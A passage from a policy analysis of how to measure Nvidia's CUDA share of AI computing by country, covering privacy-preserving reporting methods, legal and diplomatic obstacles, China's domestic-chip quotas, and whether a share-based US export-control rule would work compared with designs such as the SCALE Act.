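For the three cloud providers, the largest contribution is 60 units, so the typical error at the same ε is 85 units on a total of 100. Raising ε to 10 cuts the error to 8.5 units, but it offers almost no protection because one provider's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000.

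Differential privacy suits telemetry from thousands of small users much better than declarations from a few large providers. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and Apple and Google have used it to collect usage data from phones and browsers. For some business statistics, the bureau has used the cruder method of multiplying each establishment's figures by a random factor before adding them up. If the factors changed each provider's figure by up to 10%, a true total of 100 would be published as a figure between 90 and 110.

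### Proof from the hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a processor that protects a program and its data even from whoever operates the machine. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do recent server processors from Intel and AMD, and cloud companies sell access to them as "confidential computing".

In principle, a regulator could approve a small measuring program for customers to run alongside their jobs inside the sealed area. An attestation signed with the chip maker's key, like the one Nvidia's fleet service uses, would confirm that the approved program was running. The regulator could then accept the program's report, for instance that a job had used Nvidia's runtime for 720,000 chip-hours, while the code, data and model stayed sealed.

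This use is still experimental. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such techniques in working data centres, and that researchers had explored proofs about a model's test results more than proofs of how much computation a job used. One proposed method for verifying training data still required the developer to show the verifier sensitive material.

The regulator also has to trust the chip's maker, which would mean relying on Nvidia's keys to measure Nvidia's share. Every other vendor would need an equivalent feature, and older chips would not be covered. The operator's physical access to the machine is another weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000.

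The runtime definition makes most of this unnecessary because the bill already shows the chip model. Sealed hardware would be more useful for counting the jobs that contain custom CUDA code, because providers can't see that code and customers won't want to show it.

### Legal limits

European data-protection law mainly covers information about people, so a company's declaration of its chip-hours by chip model would mostly fall outside it. Telemetry is riskier because it can include IP addresses, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that even a changing IP address can be personal data. Replacing a user's name with a random identifier doesn't make a report anonymous if someone can still trace it to that person.

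The law also restricts the use of personal data for new purposes. If developers of a program such as vLLM collected usage reports to improve the program, a regulator would need a separate legal basis to obtain the raw reports. It could avoid most of this difficulty by asking instead for monthly chip-hours by vendor.

Terms of service are less of an obstacle. Cloud companies' privacy policies already let them hand over records when a government makes an enforceable request, and the companies could amend their terms to cover new measurements. It is harder for them to share data with each other, because competitors that exchange figures on customers and capacity may break antitrust law.

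Secrecy depends most on which agency collects the data. In the United States, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act covers answers that an agency collects under a promise to use them only for statistics. An official who discloses them can face up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Companies would have good reason to answer such a survey honestly, but the agency couldn't pass their answers to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to punish anyone.

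BIS could collect the figures itself and use them for enforcement, but companies would then have more reason to distort their answers. It does have ways to keep the data it receives confidential. Avellar and Grunewald note that the government withholds electronic export filings from the public for commercial and national-security reasons.

A Commerce Department survey gives some idea of how much disclosure companies will tolerate. In 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the department asked chip makers and their customers about stocks and orders. TSMC answered but withheld information about individual customers. The department published medians and other summaries, which showed that chip users' typical stocks had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. That survey was voluntary and had about 150 respondents. There are far fewer large AI clouds, so summaries of their answers would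 conceal each company's data less well.

### Foreign objections to monitoring

American allies might object to an American regulator collecting data about their companies. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they didn't adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues give examples of why trust is low on all sides: a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work, and in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

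One proposal is for providers to report to the government of the customer's country, which would then share some of the information. For a stack share, governments would only need to exchange national totals, as long as they used the same definitions. A country with only two or three cloud providers would still have to apply something like the p% rule before sending its figures abroad.

China is likely to be much less willing to allow this. It has objected even to tracking the location of chips, which reveals less than measuring their use. Avellar and Grunewald describe a tracking method in which a server in a known place sends a chip a short message, and the chip signs its reply with its own key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. They rate the method "not invasive"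 because it needs no access to a company's premises or private data.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip (Fortune, 2025). In a statement translated in heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking and said that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It based the summons on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

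The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the lawmakers' proposal, the Chip Security Act, in March 2026, and in mid-November Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. The March version would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location checks and periodic on-site audits, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had denounced the move to add the Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill.

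China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures against the November rule on rented chips. In its statement in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry complained about interference in trade but didn't mention monitoring, so the statement is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a request for anonymous national totals. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is a more definite obstacle, because it forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and BIS enforces export law.

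Some American proposals would collect far more data than measuring a stack share requires. In a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), chairman John Moolenaar proposed letting Chinese customers rent American chips up to a technical limit, with cloud providers logging each job. One of his aims was to keep those customers dependent on American technology. But logging by American companies would give Chinese labs a reason to move to Huawei's chips, which could lower CUDA's share.

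### The cost of seeing less

Each of these protections makes a false report harder to catch. In the secure sum, the third provider could enter 5 instead of 10. The total would be 95, and nobody else would see the provider's figure. With an ordinary declaration, the regulator could compare the 5 with the provider's chip purchases and electricity use.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of ten ways to verify chip exports. All five methods that need some access to a company's premises or systems get medium or high marks. Of the five that need no such access, two get low marks and two get medium. Only location checks get a high mark, but knowing where a chip is doesn't show what software it runs.

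A regulator could leave the detailed records with the provider and still partly verify its totals by checking a sample. The provider would file its totals together with a cryptographic fingerprint of its job log, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. An auditor would later choose a few hundred entries at random, and the provider would reveal only those. If the fingerprint is built with a Merkle tree, the auditor can confirm that each entry was in the original log without seeing the rest. Web browsers use the same technique to check public logs of website certificates, but nobody appears to have applied it to cloud declarations.

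Checking a sample of a provider's log or chip list can't reveal what the provider left out. An outsider can find omissions only by examining shipping records, power readings or the machines themselves, which are among the things providers most want to keep private.

The problem is worst when one company owns the chips and also builds the models. Heim and colleagues think such companies have unusually strong incentives to file false reports, and there is no separate customer whose bills could be checked against those reports. Google's TPUs are the largest example, and their figures would also be the hardest to publish without exposing Google. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for these companies. An inspector bound by secrecy could check Google's records without publishing them, but Google would have to show the inspector how much computing it has and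 how it uses it.

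## Using the share in a rule instead of a chip threshold

A share-based export rule would replace a count of chips with the vendor's share. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might loosen licences when CUDA's share of a country's AI computing fell too low, and tighten them when it recovered. Nobody appears to have published such a rule for software, so the argument below is a reconstruction from officials' statements and bills in Congress. It has four premises:

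1. It is worth keeping other countries dependent on an American vendor's software.
2. The vendor's stack share measures that dependence.
3. A regulator can measure the share accurately enough.
4. The United States can steer the share by allowing or refusing exports.

### Whether dependence is worth preserving

The aim is clearest in the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (SCALE Act), a bill John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026. The bill would make it American policy to keep foreign adversaries "reliant on United States and allied supply chains" for AI hardware and software, and to displace Chinese chips with American ones in China's market.

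Reliance gives Washington some leverage today. Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing abroad (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*).

Selling chips to keep a customer dependent also makes that customer stronger. McGuire calculates that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China might not stay dependent afterwards. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, think China may use H200 imports as a stopgap while its own chip production grows.

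Supporters of exports can reply that three million is an extreme case, and that Washington could allow the sale of fewer and weaker chips. That is a fair answer to McGuire's figure, but the case for exports then depends on a limit on quantity, which a share doesn't set.

### Whether the share measures dependence

Suppose a country adds 50 units of imported American computing and 50 units of its own in a year. The table shows three ways the next year could go.

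| | American | Domestic | Total | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Someone blocks half the imports | 25 | 50 | 75 | 33% |
| Domestic output doubles | 50 | 100 | 150 | 33% |
| Imports triple | 150 | 50 | 200 | 75% |

The share falls to 33% when imports are blocked, even though domestic chipmakers have made no progress. It also falls to 33% when domestic output doubles, the outcome officials worry about. When imports triple, the share looks very good, but the country has twice as much new computing as before.

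All three forces have affected the market in China. Nvidia had about 90% of the AI computing market there before export controls, according to Epoch AI. By August 2026, TrendForce (2026) expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90% of the high-end market that year. Huawei's progress explains part of that reversal, but so do Beijing's import restrictions and Washington's export controls, which Bruegel lists among the reasons Huawei has a captive market.

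The November 2026 limit on rented capacity could produce another misleading fall. 정 reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that 24% of Chinese firms' AI computing comes from Nvidia chips rented abroad and 22% from smuggled ones. If the limit ended all the rentals and nothing else changed, the combined share from these two sources would fall from 46% to 29% (22 of the remaining 76 units). Including Nvidia chips that China bought legally would raise both figures, but the share would still fall. A share-based rule might then require BIS to loosen licences in response to a fall that its own control had caused.

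A regulator could partly correct for blocked imports by holding them at the previous year's level:

adjusted share = last year's imports ÷ (last year's imports + this year's domestic output)

In the table, the adjusted share stays at 50% when someone blocks half the imports and falls to 33% when domestic output doubles. The correction isn't perfect, because blocking an import can lead the customer to finance a domestic rival. The adjusted share also measures only who supplies the computing, not how hard it would be to leave CUDA. Moonshot's difficulty, for example, is that China can't make enough chips, which would also be a problem for a lab with no CUDA code.

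### Whether the measurement is good enough

An estimate for China would probably have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. One of the main reasons is that estimates of smuggled chips range widely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

The Institute for Progress's estimate of 22% is a share of a total that includes computing rented abroad. Without the rented computing, the smuggled share rises to 29%, which is fairly close to the other estimate of a third. This gives slightly more confidence in the middle of the range but doesn't narrow the range, whose top is more than five times its bottom.

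Governments often act on uncertain statistics, but an estimate this rough supports only a rule that reacts to large changes, because a legal threshold needs accuracy at one particular number.

### Whether exports can steer the share

In January 2026 Washington opened a route for H200 sales to China, but Beijing decided how many its companies could buy. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*, a Reuters story, identifies Beijing's hesitation as the main barrier to shipments. Chinese authorities then approved about 400,000 chips for those three companies. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the approvals were restrictive and the companies had not placed orders under them.

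In July Beijing planned a more limited opening to Nvidia's H200 chips. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) reports that companies would get fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what they had requested, and could use them only for training and only on public data. They were to use Chinese processors to serve their models. Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* reports that Beijing had been withholding permission for purchases in order to protect domestic chipmakers. By November Nvidia had stopped planning for any such sales.

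For most of a year American policy allowed these exports, but the share barely changed. Washington can lower the share on its own by refusing licences, but it needs Beijing's consent to raise it. A rule that loosens licensing when the share is low therefore depends on Beijing. If Beijing kept refusing, the share would go on falling and licensing would stay loose indefinitely.

The premise is more plausible in countries whose governments don't ration foreign chips, because American licences probably have a large effect on what companies there buy. The November rule also gives Washington some control over what Chinese firms rent in those countries.

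### Chinese quotas on domestic chips

China already uses share rules, but they count chips by origin instead of measuring software. In March 2024, Shanghai's government published a plan for domestic chips to make up more than half of the computing chips in the city's new AI data centres by 2025 (SMM, 2024). The plan set the same minimum for storage.

That local target may have become a national requirement. PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than* traces the claim to one adviser in the data-centre industry, whom the South China Morning Post didn't name. PC Gamer describes a rule for data-centre operators nationwide, while Tom's Hardware's *China mandates domestic firms source 50 percent of chips from Chinese producers* limits it to publicly owned ones. The evidence for Shanghai's target is much better than for a national quota.

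Shanghai has since set a target in computing power. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027 年）* (2025) aims for 200 exaFLOPS (200 × 10^18 operations per second) of AI computing in the city by 2027, with more than 70% of it "self-controllable", an official Chinese term for technology free of foreign control. The target doesn't specify a number format, so 200 exaFLOPS could mean about 200,000 H100s at 16 bits or half as many at 8 bits. If a city measured its domestic chips at 8 bits and its foreign chips at 16, it could appear to meet the 70% target while missing it.

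In November 2025, Beijing went beyond a quota and banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* reports that most large Chinese data centres have received some government money, so the ban could affect the great majority of current projects. One facility in the north-west that had planned to use Nvidia chips has stopped work. The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) notes that developers used to Nvidia's software had been reluctant to switch, which helps explain why the government made switching compulsory.

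Beijing also tied H200 purchases to domestic ones. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) describes a fixed ratio between Nvidia's products and domestic chips. If that means 70 H200s for every 30 domestic chips, Nvidia's share of the computing power bought would be roughly 75% if the domestic chips are Ascend 910Cs and 82% if they are the slower Ascend 950s. Officials may never have written the terms down. Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed* reported that Beijing would pass on any such limits through "window guidance", or informal instructions to companies.

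Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, relays a Bloomberg report that Beijing is drafting a larger quota, under which local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips, in a planned national network of AI data centres. Sacks's target for American technology worldwide is also 80%. If the plan takes effect, a large part of China's computing will not count toward his target, whatever exports Washington licenses.

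Under the runtime definition, a quota on domestic chips also limits CUDA's share. Such a quota is much easier to enforce than a national stack share because it applies to a single buyer or site. The buyer controls both parts of the fraction and can prove compliance with invoices, so nobody has to estimate smuggling, rented capacity or hours of use.

It is hard to tell how much the quotas have achieved. Chinese suppliers' market share rose as the quotas spread, but American controls were also keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China. MERICS, a German research institute on China, adds that smaller companies with less acute computing needs were being drawn to domestic chips anyway.

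### The vendor's interest in the result

A rule that treats CUDA's dominance as a public goal would benefit Nvidia, whose margins on chips Bruegel puts at 70% to 80%. When Stan reported the company's quota on Chinese cloud business, Nvidia said in its response that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide." Nvidia may be right, but it would say this even if exports did not serve the public interest.

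The rule could also work against other American companies. If cloud companies in a country replaced a tenth of their Nvidia chips with AMD's, CUDA's share would fall and BIS might loosen Nvidia's licences, even though the country would depend on American technology as much as before. Officials could avoid this by measuring the combined share of all American stacks. Nvidia would still gain most from looser licences as long as it sold most of the chips.

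Nvidia could also influence the figure. It holds the best data on its own chips and could misreport it, or it could delay shipments for half a year to bring the share below the line, then apply under the looser policy. An independent auditor could catch false data but couldn't prevent a delay. The best protection is probably to avoid basing any licence on a single measurement.

### How the rival designs compare

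Published proposals mostly limit China's computing relative to America's or limit chip exports according to what China can make. Moolenaar's August 2025 letter, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed a *rolling technical threshold*. American companies could sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best chip it makes at commercial scale, and China's total computing could not exceed 10% of America's. The SCALE Act set the chip limit at 110% of the Chinese chip's performance, with a much lower limit on the total. Phillips-Robins and Tan would also match exports to widely available Chinese chips, but aim for an American lead of about 8 or 9 to 1 in total computing.

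| Design | What officials must know | What an error does | Who could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on chips or performance | Specifications and shipments | Little at first, but the cap becomes outdated | Vendors, with chips just under the limit; operators, by splitting sites |
| 2025 letter: rolling threshold, 10% total | China's best mass-produced chip and both countries' totals | Wrongly opens or closes sales until the next estimate | Beijing, by hiding output |
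| SCALE Act: 110% of a Chinese chip, 5% total | The same, plus Chinese demand | Can leave the chip limit too high for years | Beijing, by concentrating or spreading production |
| Lead of 8 or 9 to 1 | Both totals, including smuggling and how long chips last | Changes the number of chips for sale severalfold | Smugglers, and anyone who can influence the estimates |
| Stack share | All computing in use, and its software | Can reverse the decision near the threshold | The vendor, cloud companies and Beijing |

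Even a limit set as a simple percentage of American computing depends on what officials count. If the United States had about three quarters of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it had 15 million, and the 2025 letter's limit for China would be 10% of that, or 1.5 million. On ChinaTalk's figures, the chips China bought legally or made itself come to 9% of the American total. Adding smuggled chips raises that to 12%, and adding chips rented abroad raises it to 19%. The letter defines China's total as its own production plus chips sold into China, so whether China is over the limit may depend on whether a smuggled chip counts as sold.

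The letter also shows how a wrong estimate would affect the limit. It relied on the Commerce Department's projection of at most 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025, about 600,000 fewer than later counts. At the 910C's rated speed, the uncounted chips would equal 450,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of China's allowance.

#### The SCALE Act's limits

The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) presents the bill as a predictable system based on objective metrics. Under the bill, BIS would presume denial of any licence that took adversaries' AI hardware, including what they rent abroad, above 5% of the American total. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American lead over China at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, so China alone is already at 8% to 11%. Nearly every application would therefore probably face a presumption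 of denial from the first day. That would make it hard for American chips to crowd out Chinese ones, which is one of the bill's stated aims.

Where the 110% limit did apply, it would exclude the H200, which has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. The Chinese chip would count only if production of that model alone could meet at least 25% of adversaries' annual demand. This requirement prevents Beijing from raising the limit with a prototype, but it adds a quantity that is hard to define. SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000 910Cs for 2025, about 16% of the accelerator cards shipped in China that year, so the chip would have failed a test based on card counts. If no chip passes, the bill calls for a policy of denial.

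Epoch AI expects about 750,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 to be a single new model. That would be around 35% of the high-end Chinese chips that DIGITIMES forecasts. But if demand includes the chips companies wanted and couldn't get, the model's share could fall below 25%.

Under the bill, the limit for individual chips also can't fall from one assessment to the next unless the Commerce Secretary identifies a specific security threat. Suppose the 910C qualified one year. Its total processing performance is about 12,000, so the limit would be about 13,200. If Huawei then moved its production to the Ascend 950, at 8,000, a fresh calculation would give 8,800, but the limit would normally stay at 13,200. If an overestimate made the limit too high, it would normally stay too high as well.

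#### What a ratio leaves room for

Phillips-Robins and Tan's ratio can be applied without measuring Chinese demand, but the number of chips it allows depends heavily on the estimate of the present US lead. With 15 million H100-equivalents in the United States, a lead of 8 to 1 would allow China 1.875 million. If the present lead is 12 to 1, China has 1.25 million and could buy about 625,000 H200s. If the lead is 9 to 1, China could buy only about 210,000.

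They acknowledge this weakness, warning that intelligence agencies aren't suited to this kind of commercial estimate and that a mistake in a yearly figure would affect a year of orders and last as long as the chips do. They also suggest choosing the target ratio according to which mistake would be worse. A government more afraid of strengthening China should set it cautiously, and one more afraid of losing sales can be more generous.

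A ratio addresses the problem of a large stock better than a share does, but it limits China's computing only relative to America's. If American computing doubled, China's allowance would double too. A fixed cap is the only design in the table that limits the absolute amount, and BIS can calculate it from records it already has.

### Testing a sample rule

Under a simple version of the stack-share rule, BIS presumes that it will approve licences for H200s when CUDA's share of a country's AI computing is below 50%, and otherwise reviews them case by case. In the earlier example, declarations covered 80% of computing and showed a 60% CUDA share, so the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 68%.

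The rule can't be applied to that range until someone decides who bears the burden of proof. BIS keeps reviewing licences case by case if it uses the declared 60%, or if it waits until the share is certainly below 50%. It must loosen them now if the possibility of a share below 50% is enough. Most of the range is above 50%, but that doesn't make a lower share improbable, because operators have reasons not to make declarations.

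With 80% coverage, BIS could be sure the share was below 50% only if the declared share were under 37.5%, and sure it was at least 50% only if the declared share were 62.5% or more. A declared share between those figures would be inconclusive. With 95% coverage, this inconclusive range shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 5. The rule would therefore work tolerably where nearly every operator reports, but badly in China.

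The burden of proof should probably fall on those who want to loosen the controls, because BIS can reverse a mistaken licence refusal the next year but can't recall chips that have already been exported.

False reports matter more when a vendor's true share is near the threshold. If BIS used the declared figure, a vendor with a true share of 60% could bring it below 50% by getting just over a third of its computing left out of the declarations, or just over a sixth attributed to someone else.

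Suppose all the data were perfect. The rule would still have a serious flaw, because American sales would have to keep pace with Chinese production. To hold new supply at a share *S* while domestic factories add *D* units, the country must import:

D × S ÷ (1 − S)

A 50% share would require one imported unit for each domestic one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, so Nvidia would have to supply the same amount. At Sacks's 80%, Nvidia would have to supply four times as much, about 3.5 million, which is more than in the scenario that alarms McGuire. The rule would require more American computing as Beijing spent more on its own chip factories.

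BIS could add a limit on China's total computing, which would stop the stock from growing too large. But whenever the limit applied, BIS would decide the licence based on the limit, regardless of the share.

### Weaker uses of the share

**A published indicator** would avoid most of these problems because no licence would depend on it. Tang and Tran argue that the United States has not decided what export controls should achieve or how to measure their success. To publish a yearly figure, officials would at least have to choose a definition.

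The U.S. House of Representatives bill would produce much of the data. It would require a report to Congress on the AI hardware installed in each country of concern, quarter by quarter, with Chinese-designed chips listed separately from imports. The report would also estimate how much hardware those countries' companies own or rent abroad. Congress's analysts could use the report to calculate the American share of installed capacity, though not of the computing done. They should publish the share with its range and the absolute amounts, so that readers can tell whether a change came from a blocked import or a new Chinese factory.

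**A trigger for review** would give the share some legal effect without making it decisive. For example, a rule could require BIS to investigate when the estimated share moved by more than 20 percentage points in two years. Its staff would find out whether the cause was Beijing's purchasing rules, an American control, a change in the data or a real move to Huawei's software. A false alarm would take up some months of staff time. BIS expects to have more people for such tasks. 정 reports that it is increasing its export-control officers abroad from 8 last year to 20 by the end of this year, and plans to have 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the money.

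The share could also be **one factor in licensing**, alongside the buyer, the chip and the country's total computing. This would fit the case-by-case review that H200 applications already receive. But officials might cite the share only when it supported a decision they had already made. BIS could limit that by publishing the range it used for the share and its reason for believing the share had changed.

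This kind of factor would be most useful outside China. If a cloud company in Malaysia showed that it would buy Huawei chips unless it got Nvidia's, BIS could check its declarations, and a licence might change what it bought. An application to sell to China would give BIS far less to check, and Beijing could refuse the chips even if BIS approved the sale.
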